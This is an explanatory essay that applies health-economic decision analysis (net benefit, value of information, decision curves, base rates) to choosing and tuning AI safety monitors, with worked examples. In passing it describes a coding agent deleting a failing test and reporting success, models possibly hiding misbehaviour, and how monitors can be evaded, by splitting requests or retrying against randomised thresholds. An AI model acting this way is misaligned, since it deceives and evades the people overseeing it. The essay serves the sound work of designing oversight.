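# Valuing AI safety monitors when error costs and base rates are deeply uncertain

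## What a safety monitor does and why its value is hard to state

A safety monitor reviews an AI system's activity and raises an alert when it detects possible misbehaviour or misuse. An AI misbehaves when, for example, a coding agent (a model that carries out software tasks by itself) deletes a failing test and reports success. Misuse is by a person, such as a user who gets a model to help with a fraud. Training and testing do not rule out either, so AI developers run monitors on deployed models.

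Anyone who sets up a monitor has to decide which detectors to run, on what traffic, how suspicious a session must look before it triggers an alert, and who reads the alerts. A configuration is one complete set of these choices. Choosing between configurations would be easy if we knew how often misbehaviour occurs and how much harm a missed case or a false alarm causes, but nobody knows any of these well. Health economists have studied similar choices for decades, such as whether a health service should pay for a screening test of uncertain accuracy. Their methods are routine in health technology assessment, which evaluates medical treatments and tests, including their cost, to decide which ones a health system should adopt. Applying these methods to AI monitors is new, and nobody appears to have published a full analysis of this kind for a language-model monitor.

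An AI lab faces the choice when it decides how to monitor the agents its own staff use. It can see its traffic and run tests, but it may have little idea how much damage a serious failure would do. A company that buys safeguards from a vendor often knows what an interruption costs its business but has to take the monitor's accuracy largely on trust. An outside reviewer, such as an auditor or a government institute, has to judge whether the lab or the company chose sensibly, usually with less data than either.

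### From transcript to alert

A safety monitor examines transcripts, one for each AI session. A transcript records the instructions, the model's replies, the commands the model ran and their results. Thousands or millions of transcripts arrive on a typical day. A detector that uses little compute gives each one a suspicion score. Those that score above a threshold get a second check, often by a language model that reads them more closely and discards many. People review the remaining alerts, close most of them and escalate the few that look serious.

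Much of this monitoring happens after the fact. If an agent finishes a harmful session at 3 a.m. and a reviewer opens the transcript at 9 a.m., the review may help repair the damage or prevent a repeat, but the first harm has already happened. Catching a case is therefore not the same as averting its harm, and the longer the delay, the less harm the review can avert.

Each transcript ends in one of four ways. The monitor flags a bad transcript (caught) or passes it (missed); it flags a harmless transcript (a false alarm) or passes it (correctly passed). Four rates describe how the traffic divides:

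- The base rate is the share of transcripts that contain the misbehaviour the monitor is meant to catch.
- Recall is the share of truly bad transcripts that the monitor flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags.
- Coverage is the share of all traffic that it sees.

Testers measure a monitor's recall on the transcripts it reads, so the share of all bad transcripts it catches also depends on its coverage. If bad transcripts are spread evenly, a monitor with 50% recall that reads 60% of the traffic catches 30% of them. It catches fewer if they cluster in the traffic it doesn't read. A reviewer can also approve a bad transcript that the monitor flagged.

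Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, because the monitor flags more bad transcripts and more harmless ones. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, because it doesn't distinguish bad transcripts from harmless ones.

### Twenty bad transcripts in a million

Rarity does more than anything else to make monitors look worse in use than in testing. Take a million transcripts of which 20 are bad, and a monitor that sees them all, with a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.08%. The figures are invented for illustration. In a test report the false-positive rate would look excellent, since the monitor correctly passes 99.92% of harmless transcripts. The million divides like this:

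| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless | about 800 | about 999,180 | 999,980 |
| Total | about 810 | about 999,190 | 1,000,000 |

Reviewers open about 810 transcripts to find ten bad ones, so roughly one alert in 81 is true. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general rule is

$$\text{share of alerts that are true} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

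Doubling recall to 100%, its maximum, would raise the share of alerts that are true only from 1.2% to 2.4%. The false-positive rate has much more room to improve. Reducing it to about one in 100,000, eighty times lower than in the example, would make half of the alerts true.

The classic statement of this problem in computer security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it tests for is. In Axelsson's first example, a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, so a positive result means only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, the same 20 in a million as above. Even a detector that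 missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson reviewed published results for existing detectors, and several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

He worried more about how the person reading the alarms would respond. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false, and he expected a security officer to learn to ignore them all. He acknowledged that he had no experiments from computer security to support this. An AI lab can also put a second model between the first detector and the human, a remedy his lone officer lacked. That helps, but the arithmetic then applies to the false-positive rate of the whole chain, measured by what reaches a reviewer, and the second model may discard some true alerts along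 with the false ones.

Such a monitor can still be worth using. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly when most are false, while ignoring alarms makes the detector worthless. With ten catches and 800 false alarms, and leaving aside the cost of running the monitor, it is worth using if the benefit of one catch outweighs the harm of eighty false alarms. It would easily meet that condition if each false alarm took ten minutes of a reviewer's time and each catch was a sabotaged training run. It might not if each alert froze a paying customer's account and each catch was a minor breach of the rules.

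How much a catch must be worth to justify the monitor depends on the base rate. If two transcripts in a million are bad instead of 20, the same monitor raises 800 false alarms for every bad transcript it catches, so a catch has to outweigh 800 false alarms. If 200 in a million are bad, a catch has to outweigh only eight. A hundredfold range in the base rate therefore produces a hundredfold range in how much a catch must be worth. A range that wide is plausible for behaviour that developers seldom see and that a capable model might hide.

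The monitor's own records do little to narrow the uncertainty. They show how many alerts were correct but not how much misbehaviour the monitor missed, since nobody reads the transcripts it passed. Developers therefore estimate recall on transcripts written to contain an attack, which helps only to the extent that real misbehaviour resembles those attacks. Axelsson saw the same weakness in the main evaluation of his day, where detection rates fell sharply on attacks new to the detectors. He called his own base rate subjective and asked for someone to measure it.

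### When information is worth paying for

When so much is unknown, it is natural to measure first, but measurement takes time and money, and a lab could keep measuring indefinitely. Decision theorists consider a measurement worthwhile only if its result could change what someone does.

Suppose a company can run a monitor for $100,000 a year (all figures are again invented). It thinks the monitor would avert either $300,000 or $20,000 of harm a year, and finds the two equally likely. The average is $160,000, so given what it knows now, the company should run the monitor, for an expected gain of $60,000 a year. Now an investigator offers to find out which figure is right. Half the time the answer will be $300,000, and the company will run the monitor as it already planned to. The other half of the time the answer will be $20,000, and the company will drop the monitor and avoid a loss of $80,000.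 Averaged over both cases, the answer is worth $40,000. If the investigator charges $50,000, the company should decline, even though the investigation would settle the question.

The size of an uncertainty is a poor guide to the value of removing it. If the lower figure were $120,000 instead of $20,000, the monitor would pay for itself either way. The company would still be very unsure how much harm the monitor averts, but finding out would be worth nothing to it because the answer wouldn't change its decision.

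*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 1996) gives some general properties of this quantity. Leaving aside what it takes to obtain, perfect information never has negative value to someone who uses it well, because they can always do what they would have done without it. Perfect information about something has zero value if that thing has no bearing on the outcome once the action is fixed. If one quantity matters only through another, knowing the first is never worth more than knowing the second, provided the choice influences neither. For example, if the number of would-be fraudsters among a model's users matters only because it affects the base rate, a lab gains at least as much from learning the base rate as from learning that number.

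The idea of putting a value on information predates AI monitoring by decades. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, a study of spending on the Great Barrier Reef, traces it to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work on statistical decision theory at Harvard in 1961. Poh and Horvitz define the value of perfect information as the most a decision-maker would pay to have it before acting, a definition they take from papers Ronald Howard published in 1966 and 1967. Environmental, agricultural and medical researchers later adopted the method, which in medicine conflicted with an established rule for making decisions.

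### Deciding on the average

The customary rule was statistical significance, which required a new treatment to beat the old one in a trial by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) argued that a health system should instead adopt whichever option has the highest expected net benefit, meaning the monetary value of its benefits minus its costs, averaged over everything still uncertain. The remaining uncertainty should affect only the decision whether to pay for more research.

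The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* starts from the fact that the decision cannot wait, because some treatment will be in use tomorrow. If the new treatment has the higher expected net benefit and the health system keeps the old one because the difference is not statistically significant, patients bear an avoidable loss on average. The size of that loss does not depend on which treatment is current practice. The post also grants that a payer can keep its money and wait for better evidence. But waiting has consequences too, since patients go on receiving whatever they receive now.

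*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a statistician who has to catch a train. One bus reaches the station on time in 70% of cases and the other in 67%, but there are far too few data for the difference to be statistically significant. The statistician should still take the first bus, because they have to take one of them and no evidence favours the second. Afterwards, it may be sensible to collect more journey times for the next trip.

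They also work out the consequences of insisting on statistical significance. In a hypothetical study of 600 men, using a model to predict prostate cancer avoids a net nine biopsies per 100 patients, but its advantage over giving everyone a biopsy falls just short of significance. Proving that advantage would take four or five times as many patients, or, for doctors who worry more about missing a cancer, 12,000 or far more. Meanwhile, men would keep having biopsies they didn't need. They warn that opponents of curbs on tobacco and pollution used calls for further research to avoid acting at all.

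In *Smaller clinical trials for decision making*, Graves, Barnett and colleagues (2018) reanalysed a trial of health advice by text message for 710 heart patients. They drew smaller samples from its data, 500 times at each size, and repeated the economic analysis. Even with 100 patients, every sample favoured adopting the programme. By the usual statistical test, about 30% of samples would have failed to show an effect even with 700 patients. Graves and colleagues concede that small trials can exaggerate a benefit, and that their own example may have done so. They also say that a trial built for decisions should be larger than a conventional one when rare adverse events carry heavy costs. This condition applies to safety monitors, so their evaluation should follow Claxton's rule rather than a general preference for small studies.

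Under the rule, a lab treats having no monitor as one more configuration with its own expected losses. It doesn't favor that option for being current practice, or favor a monitor for looking cautious. A lab that waits for proof before switching a monitor on has chosen to go without one in the meantime.

The rule has exceptions, which Claxton's university later described. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* explains that a health system should sometimes hold back a treatment that looks worthwhile, because wide use would make the needed research harder to do or would commit money that could not be recovered if later evidence went against the treatment. A long contract for a monitor would raise the second problem.

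British practice moved toward Claxton's position. In its 2008 methods guide, NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, required analyses to express uncertainty as probabilities and recommended value-of-information analysis for judging whether more evidence was needed. Its 2013 guide kept both. A task force of ISPOR, the professional society for health economics, later published good-practice advice in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020). But the ideas took longer to become familiar. In *Expected health benefits of additional evidence*, Claxton, Griffin and colleagues (2013) still expected research reviewers to find it strange that the consequences of uncertainty matter more than the precision of an estimate.

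Researchers have begun to apply this way of thinking to AI, starting in medicine. *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI* (Mikkelsen, 2026) examines a technical correction to software that searches patient records. The correction improves the search in some hospitals' systems and damages it in others. In the main analysis, applying it everywhere makes sense only if it helps more than half of the systems. The correction costs about €1,468 over five years, which is so little compared with the value at stake that no plausible error in the price could change the decision. Nobody had tested the correction on any of the 55 published systems that Mikkelsen reviewed, so the share it helps could not be estimated from the literature, and Mikkelsen declined to base the main results on a guess. The study recommends that a hospital first try the correction on a sample of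 its own records.

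## Writing the choice of monitor as a net-benefit calculation

To choose the configuration with the highest expected net benefit, a company needs a list of configurations and a formula that gives each one a monetary value. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count.

### Listing the options

The list should include the option of having no monitor, as well as mixed arrangements, such as a lightweight detector backed by a language model. Two thresholds on the same detector count as two configurations.

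The closest published precedent is an engineering paper, *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), which compares three ways of checking X-ray images of welds. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British principle for how far to reduce a risk.) A human inspector can read every image, a neural network can read every image, or the network can read them all and the inspector only those in which it reports one of the two more serious defects. For a sound weld, the third option was the cheapest, at an expected £44 per image, against £93 for the network alone and £350 for the inspector alone, so a comparison of just the inspector and the network would have missed it.

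*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares ways of releasing an advanced AI model by the expected harm from cyberattacks, using dollar figures it treats as illustrative. By its estimates for June 2026, internal use was the only option that clearly kept the harm from the most advanced models below an acceptable range. A limit of this kind only separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones, whereas net benefit ranks the acceptable ones.

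Take a company whose staff use AI coding agents and that is considering three configurations. All the figures in this example are invented.

- A is no monitor.
- B is a cheap detector that flags half of the bad transcripts.
- C is a language-model reviewer that reads every transcript and flags about 80% of the bad ones, at ten times the running cost of B.

People review the alerts from B or C.

All three need the same unit, traffic and period. If one monitor's false-positive rate is per session and another's is per command, the two rates are not comparable, because a session with a hundred commands gives the second monitor a hundred chances to raise a false alarm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) had a similar mismatch. Some of its monitors were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and classify the session continually as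 it unfolds, while others were language models that classified whole sessions. It compared their false-positive rates on the same 3,217 harmless sessions. In the example, the unit is one transcript, the period is a month, and the traffic is 1,000,000 transcripts, all of which B or C would check.

### The formula

$$\text{net benefit} = N\,(b\,r\,h - f\,v - k)$$

*N* is the number of transcripts, and *b*, *r* and *f* are the base rate, recall and false-positive rate as before. The other three are amounts of money:

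- *h* is the harm averted per catch.
- *v* is the cost of reviewing one false alarm.
- *k* is the cost of running the monitor on one transcript.

The first term in the brackets is the average harm the monitor averts per transcript. The other two are the company's costs of using the monitor.

If a failure does $40,000 of damage and a review the next morning can save only a quarter of that, *h* is $10,000. The cost of reviewing the true alert also has to be subtracted, but at $50 a review this hardly matters.

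Strictly, *f* applies only to harmless transcripts, so the second term should include a factor of (1 − *b*). The formula omits this factor because it would lower the number of false alarms by no more than 0.002%, given at most 20 bad transcripts in a million. If a monitor checks only part of the traffic, *N* is the number of transcripts it checks and *b* is the base rate among those.

Having no monitor scores zero because it prevents no harm and costs nothing. The harm still happens, but the formula counts only the harm each configuration removes. An analyst can instead add the remaining harm to the cost of monitoring and choose the lowest total, as Di Francesco and colleagues did with their welds, and the ranking will be the same.

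### Filling in the example

Monitor B raises 800 false alarms a month and costs $10,000 to run. Monitor C raises 2,000 and costs $100,000. The company knows these figures and B's recall. It is unsure about four other inputs, which it regards as independent, meaning that learning one would tell it nothing about the rest. This example assumes its inputs, but they would be much harder to estimate for a real monitor.

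| Uncertain input | Possible values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts per month | 2 or 20, equally likely | 11 |
| Harm averted per catch | $10,000 (80%) or $100,000 (20%) | $28,000 |
| Cost of one review | $25 or $75, equally likely | $50 |
| Recall of C | 60% or 100%, equally likely | 80% |

A monitor that caught every bad transcript would avert 11 × $28,000 = $308,000 of harm a month, on average. B averts half of this and C averts 80%.

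| Expected, per month | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | $0 | $154,000 | $246,400 |
| Reviewing false alarms | $0 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Running the monitor | $0 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| **Net benefit** | **$0** | **$104,000** | **$46,400** |

The company should choose B. C is the better detector, with an expected 8.8 catches a month against B's 5.5, but its extra catches avert $92,400 of harm and cost $150,000.

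Multiplying the averages works only because the inputs are independent. Suppose the harm per catch could be $100,000 only when 20 transcripts are bad, perhaps because a single cause, such as a flaw in the agent's training, would make failures both common and severe. With the same overall odds for each input, the expected harm would rise from $308,000 to $470,000. B would then be worth $185,000 and C $176,000, nearly a tie. Two people who agree on every row of the input table can therefore still disagree about how much a monitor is worth.

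### Break-even points

The company may find it easier to ask how much harm would justify each monitor than to defend one estimate of the harm. Let *H* be the harm that a perfect monitor would avert in a month, which averages $308,000 in the example. If C's recall and the cost of a review are held at their average values, B costs $50,000 a month in total and C costs $200,000.

B beats no monitor when half of *H* exceeds $50,000:

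$$0.5\,H > 50{,}000 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad H > \$100{,}000$$

C beats B when the extra 30% of *H* that it averts exceeds the extra $150,000 that it costs:

$$0.3\,H > 150{,}000 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad H > \$500{,}000$$

So the company should run no monitor if it expects less than $100,000 of harm a month, B if it expects between $100,000 and $500,000, and C if it expects more. C is better than no monitor once *H* passes $250,000, but this third break-even point doesn't affect the choice because B is better than both at that level.

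The company's estimate falls well inside the range for B, but it averages very different possibilities. Two bad transcripts at $10,000 each would cause $20,000 of harm, and 20 at $100,000 each would cause $2 million. Each of the two mixed cases would cause $200,000. Each of the three configurations is therefore the best choice in some case the company thinks possible, so better information might be worth buying.

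Di Francesco and colleagues also calculated break-even points for welds. The mixed arrangement was cheapest for sound welds, but full manual inspection was cheapest for every type of defect, because the network sometimes passed defective welds as sound and a weld that fails in service is expensive. If the three types of defect are equally common, the mixed arrangement is better when more than about 84.5% of a project's welds are sound. They deliberately favored manual inspection in the comparison by assuming that inspectors never err. The monitor example rests on the same assumption, with every true alert leading to a catch. If reviewers wrongly closed one true alert in five, B's effective recall would be 40%, and the harm needed to justify it would rise from $100,000 to $125,000.

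### What the formula leaves out

The calculation leaves out delay to users. A monitor that has to approve each action before the agent takes it slows everyone down, but *k* covers only the cost of computing. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* estimates how much arithmetic each monitor needs and separately measures how much monitoring slows the model's service. The simplest remedy is to price the delay and add it to *k*. If C delayed each session by enough to cost the user five cents' worth of time, the company would lose $50,000 a month, more than C's whole expected net benefit.

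If a false alarm stops the agent or freezes an account, *v* should include the cost of that interruption as well as the reviewer's time. B is worth having as long as a false alarm costs less than $180 in total, and C as long as it costs less than about $73.

Timing affects the value of a catch. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used about 6,200 synthetic transcripts to measure when each monitor raised its first flag. In some, a user split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. One monitor flagged 94% of these attacks, but even at its best threshold, its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack in only 43% of them. For most monitors, nearly all of the shortfall came from flags raised before the first harmful step. Late flags reduce *h*, but an early flag on a real attack can still prevent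 the harm, so the net-benefit formula should usually count it as a catch, with an added penalty if it interrupts work that was legitimate up to then.

Pramod and colleagues also tested transcripts in which the agent refused the harmful request at the point where it would have had to act on it. With most of the underlying language models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. A refused attempt does no damage, but a team looking for malicious users would want to see it, so a company has to decide whether to count it as bad before estimating a base rate.

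The formula also leaves out deterrence because it uses the same base rate for every configuration. Some people may not attempt misuse because they know about a monitor, but the formula doesn't count this as a benefit. More determined attackers may learn what the monitor misses, which lowers its recall. An analyst who can estimate these effects can use a separate base rate and recall for each configuration.

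### When to raise an alert

So far B and C have come with fixed thresholds, but the company can choose those too. Suppose a transcript has probability *p* of being bad. Flagging it gains *h* if it is bad and loses *v* if it is harmless. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

$$p\,h > (1-p)\,v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{v}{v+h}$$

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) gives the same rule for doctors, with *h* as the profit from treating a sick person and *v* as the loss from treating a healthy one. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two. In the example, catching a bad transcript is worth 560 reviews on average, so the company should flag any transcript with more than about a 0.18% chance of being bad. Across the values the company considers possible, the right threshold ranges from 0.025% to 0.74%.

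The running cost doesn't appear in the rule because the company has already paid for the scoring by the time a transcript has a score. It matters when deciding whether to have the monitor at all.

At a threshold of 0.18%, people have to read transcripts that are almost certainly harmless. The rule assumes that they keep reading carefully, which Axelsson doubted. If their attention slips as false alarms accumulate, each additional alert also makes them less likely to catch a harmful transcript among the others, and the threshold should be higher.

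The rule applies to the least suspicious transcript that the monitor flags, and the average alert can be misleading. About 0.7% of B's alerts are true, comfortably above 0.18%, yet the ones that barely crossed the threshold may be well below it. To check this, an analyst can plot recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, which gives what statisticians call a ROC curve. Lowering the threshold moves the monitor along the curve, and Rousson and Zumbrunn give the slope at which to stop:

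$$\text{slope} = \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{v}{h}$$

In the example, the slope is about 162. Reviewing another hundred false alarms a month costs $5,000, so accepting them is worthwhile only if recall rises by at least 1.6 percentage points.

A common alternative is to pick the threshold that maximises recall minus the false-positive rate, a measure called the Youden index. This means stopping at a slope of one. The rule allows 10,000 more false alarms, which cost $500,000, for any gain in recall above one percentage point, even though a percentage point of recall is worth about $3,080. When Rousson and Zumbrunn applied the index to data on deaths from heart disease, it gave a cutoff of 31%, close to the 30% of people in the data who died. For doctors whose own threshold was much higher or lower than 31%, using this cutoff was worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

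Developers often weight the errors by hand instead. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests that would help with a cyberattack. Google DeepMind set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, in which the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. It first used a ratio of fifty, but lowered it because the probes missed too many attacks.

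The weights affected which detector ranked best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify requests, had the lowest error at a weight ratio of ten. At a ratio of fifty it ranked eighth, and two probes ranked first and second. The order changed partly because the probes' thresholds moved with the weights, while Flash gave the same yes-or-no answers at both ratios. Even so, a developer who chose the top-ranked detector would have deployed a different one at each ratio.

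The slope formula shows what such a ratio assumes. For a fixed set of ordinary requests and a fixed set of attacks, a ratio of ten implies that a catch is worth about 9,000 false alarms if 11 requests in a million are attacks, but only a hundred if one in a thousand is. Judging whether the weights are sensible therefore requires some idea of the base rate.

The base rate also matters because the 0.18% rule works only if scores are calibrated, meaning that about 0.18% of transcripts with a score of 0.18% really are bad. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, stress that any threshold taken from a ratio of costs relies on this assumption. Testers often build a dataset in which about half of the transcripts are bad, and a monitor calibrated to such a dataset will give scores that are far too high for real traffic. If 11 in a million real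 transcripts are bad, evidence that raises the real probability to 0.18% would produce a score of about 99.4% on the balanced dataset. A company that applied the 0.18% threshold to those scores would flag nearly everything.

Many monitors don't produce probabilities. Pramod and colleagues, for example, prompted monitors to rate suspicion from 1 to 10. With such scores, the company can try each possible threshold on test data, put the resulting recall and false-positive rate into the formula, and keep the threshold with the highest net benefit.

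### Decision curves in medicine

Doctors who use a risk score face much the same choice, but seldom put a price on a missed cancer. Vickers and colleagues introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to evaluate medical predictions by their consequences without collecting such prices. They inferred the relative cost of the two errors from the doctor's own threshold. A doctor who will order a biopsy at a 10% risk of aggressive cancer, but not below, is accepting nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. With *p*\* for this threshold, net benefit becomes

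$$\text{net benefit} = b\,r - (1-b)\,f\,\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which 10% of a group of men have an aggressive prostate cancer. A test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. At a threshold of 10%, the test has a net benefit of 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, which is equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies.

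A decision curve plots this quantity over a range of thresholds and compares it with ordering a biopsy for everyone and for no one. On these figures, the test beats both for thresholds between about 7% and 31%. A doctor with a lower threshold, who worries more about missing a cancer, should order a biopsy for every man.

The monitor formula is the medical net-benefit formula in different units. At the best threshold, *p*\*/(1 − *p*\*) equals *v*/*h*, so multiplying the medical formula by *h* and by *N* gives the monitor's net benefit before running costs. Medical studies can often ignore the cost of running a prediction model, though Vickers and colleagues describe how to subtract a "test harm" when the test is invasive or risky.

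Running costs can determine which monitor is the better choice. Before running costs, C is worth $146,400 a month and B $114,000, so a plain decision curve would rank C above B, but subtracting those costs makes B worth more than C.

In medicine, giving everyone the intervention is often normal practice. For the company, the equivalent is having people review every transcript, which would cost $50 million a month to avert $308,000 of harm, so the only default worth comparing monitors against is having no monitor.

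Medical researchers can often estimate the base rate from their own data, if the patients they studied resemble those who will get the test. Monitoring benchmarks rarely provide a usable base rate, because their designers choose how many bad transcripts to include. Case-control studies in medicine have the same problem, because researchers recruit fixed numbers of sick and healthy people. Rousson and Zumbrunn adapt decision curves to these studies, but the base rate has to come from another source.

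Decision curves suit preferences that legitimately vary between patients, because each doctor can find the relevant threshold on the plot. But the company must choose one configuration now without knowing whether a catch is worth $10,000 or $100,000, so it needs to average over the two. Millard and colleagues show that medical net benefit generally can't be averaged across thresholds, because a true positive counts as one unit at every threshold. A $10,000 catch and a $100,000 catch would count equally, which the company can avoid by measuring net benefit in money throughout.

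### Monitors on a fixed budget

Researchers who combine AI monitors often start from a budget and look for the best detection it allows. Pramod and colleagues maximise the share of attacks caught while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts. They chose that limit for a benchmark, but in the company's traffic it would allow 100,000 false alarms a month, costing $5 million.

A fixed limit on false alarms is reasonable in the short run, when a team can read only so many alerts. But a cap of 1,000 a month would rule out monitor C no matter how much harm it might prevent. If the company instead puts a price on each review, it can justify hiring more reviewers when it expects more harm.

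Other researchers budget for computing. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) pairs a probe with a language model that reviews only the cases where the probe's score is most uncertain. Sending 40% of cases to one such model worked as well as sending it all of them. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

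They also prove that, for such pairs, two fixed thresholds are enough to minimise any weighted sum of cost and error. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one. Net benefit is a weighted sum of this kind. Meeting an exact spending limit may instead require switching at random between two pairs of thresholds, and an attacker could exploit the randomness by retrying until a request gets through.

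*StepShield* (2026) calculates the saving from a cascade in which simple rules settle 74.2% of an agent's steps and a language model judges the rest. It counts the rules as free, so it puts the saving at 74.2% of the cost of having the language model judge every step. The saving hardly changes when the share of agents that misbehave rises from 1% to 20%.

A saving that large could change the company's choice. If a filter cut C's running cost by 74.2% without changing its recall or false alarms, C would be worth $120,600 a month, more than B. But the filter might also discard some bad transcripts before C reads them. If this lowered C's recall from 80% to below about 74.6%, B would be the better choice again. The company could see the saving on its computing bill within a month, but it could not detect a five-point fall in recall, because there would be perhaps 11 bad transcripts a month and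 nobody would ever identify most of them.

Budget calculations like these take each monitor's measured performance and cost as given. This is usually safe for running cost. But recall on a benchmark only estimates recall in deployment, and the base rate and the harm prevented per catch are often little better than guesses.

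## Estimating how often misbehaviour occurs and how much the monitor catches

Once a monitor is running, a company knows how many of its alerts the reviewers confirmed. If reviewers never err, the average number of confirmed alerts is

$$\text{confirmed alerts} = T\,c\,b\,r$$

where *T* is the number of transcripts in all traffic, *c* is coverage, and *b* and *r* are the base rate and recall as before. Suppose the monitor sees everything and reviewers confirm ten alerts in a million transcripts. That result fits ten bad transcripts and a perfect monitor, 20 bad transcripts and a recall of 50%, or 1,000 bad transcripts and a recall of 1%. Another million transcripts would measure the product of base rate and recall more exactly but wouldn't separate the two. The company has to learn about recall some other way, either by testing the monitor on transcripts it knows to be bad or by reading some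 of those that the monitor passed.

The product of *b* and *r* is enough to judge a monitor that the company already runs, because *b* and *r* appear in the net-benefit formula only as that product. To judge a better monitor, the company also needs to know how many bad transcripts the current one misses. If the current monitor has produced ten confirmed alerts, it has missed ten bad transcripts if its recall is 50%, and 990 if its recall is 1%.

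Estimates of the base rate and of the monitor's recall also depend on each other. If an analyst thinks recall is between 20% and 80%, ten confirmed alerts imply a base rate between 12.5 and 50 in a million, with the high base rate corresponding to the low recall. An analyst who combines the two ranges freely will include scenarios in which the monitor catches 40 bad transcripts, or only two or three, although the company saw about ten. The example of monitors A, B and C avoids this problem only because the company knows B's recall.

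### A range for recall

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal agents. Activation probes come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, and then people respond. In a test on incidents OpenAI had already recorded, the system flagged 79.6% at the most urgent level and 91.4% at any level. With weaker reviewing models, the figures were 20.4% and 63.4%.

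These percentages fit a test of 93 incidents, the smallest number that gives all four after rounding. The counts would be 74, 85, 19 and 59.

To turn such a count into a range, statisticians usually describe an uncertain proportion with a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, and its density at a proportion *p* is

$$\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta):\quad \text{density} \propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

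A Beta(1, 1) prior makes every catch rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After *x* catches in *n* attempts, the analyst adds *x* to the first parameter and *n* − *x* to the second. With 74 catches in 93 attempts, Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(75, 20), which has a mean of 79% and a 95% range of roughly 70% to 87%.

| OpenAI's test on recorded incidents | Caught | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent level | 74 of 93 | 70% to 87% |
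| Any level | 85 of 93 | 84% to 96% |
| Most urgent level, weaker reviewing models | 19 of 93 | 13% to 30% |
| Any level, weaker reviewing models | 59 of 93 | 53% to 73% |

At each level, the ranges for the stronger and weaker models are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A lab that switched to a weaker reviewing model to save money could lose most of its urgent alerts. Its own records would show only that alerts had become rarer, as they would if the agents had improved.

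The right row depends on how the lab responds to alerts. If people act within minutes on the most urgent alerts and read the rest the next day, the 74 incidents and the other 11 need different values for the harm averted per catch.

The starting distribution has little effect on the recall estimate when there are 93 cases, but it matters a great deal when estimating a low base rate. Suppose a company reads 1,000 transcripts and finds none bad. If it started from Beta(1, 1), its average estimate would be about 1,000 bad transcripts in a million, and almost all of that would come from the initial assumption. If it started from Beta(1, 99,999), which has a mean of ten in a million, the clean transcripts would lower the estimate only to 9.9 in a million, because a sample of 1,000 contains almost no information about a base rate that low.

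### When the count is zero

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitor for the coding agents its staff use had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (records of what the agents did). The monitor had raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest.

A count of zero still sets an upper limit on the rate. If a perfect monitor checks *N* independent transcripts, the chance that it finds nothing is (1 − *b*)<sup>*N*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *b* is about 3/*N*, so any higher base rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A monitor that misses some cases finds each bad transcript only with probability *r*, which raises the limit:

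$$b < \frac{3}{N\,r}$$

If we cautiously read "tens of millions" as ten million trajectories, the upper limit is three cases of the highest severity, assuming the monitor catches every one. The limit rises to about four if recall is 80%, 15 if it is 20% and 300 if it is 1%. If the monitor can't recognise a kind of misbehaviour at all, there is no limit. The monitor found no real cases of the highest severity, so OpenAI had none in that traffic on which to measure this recall.

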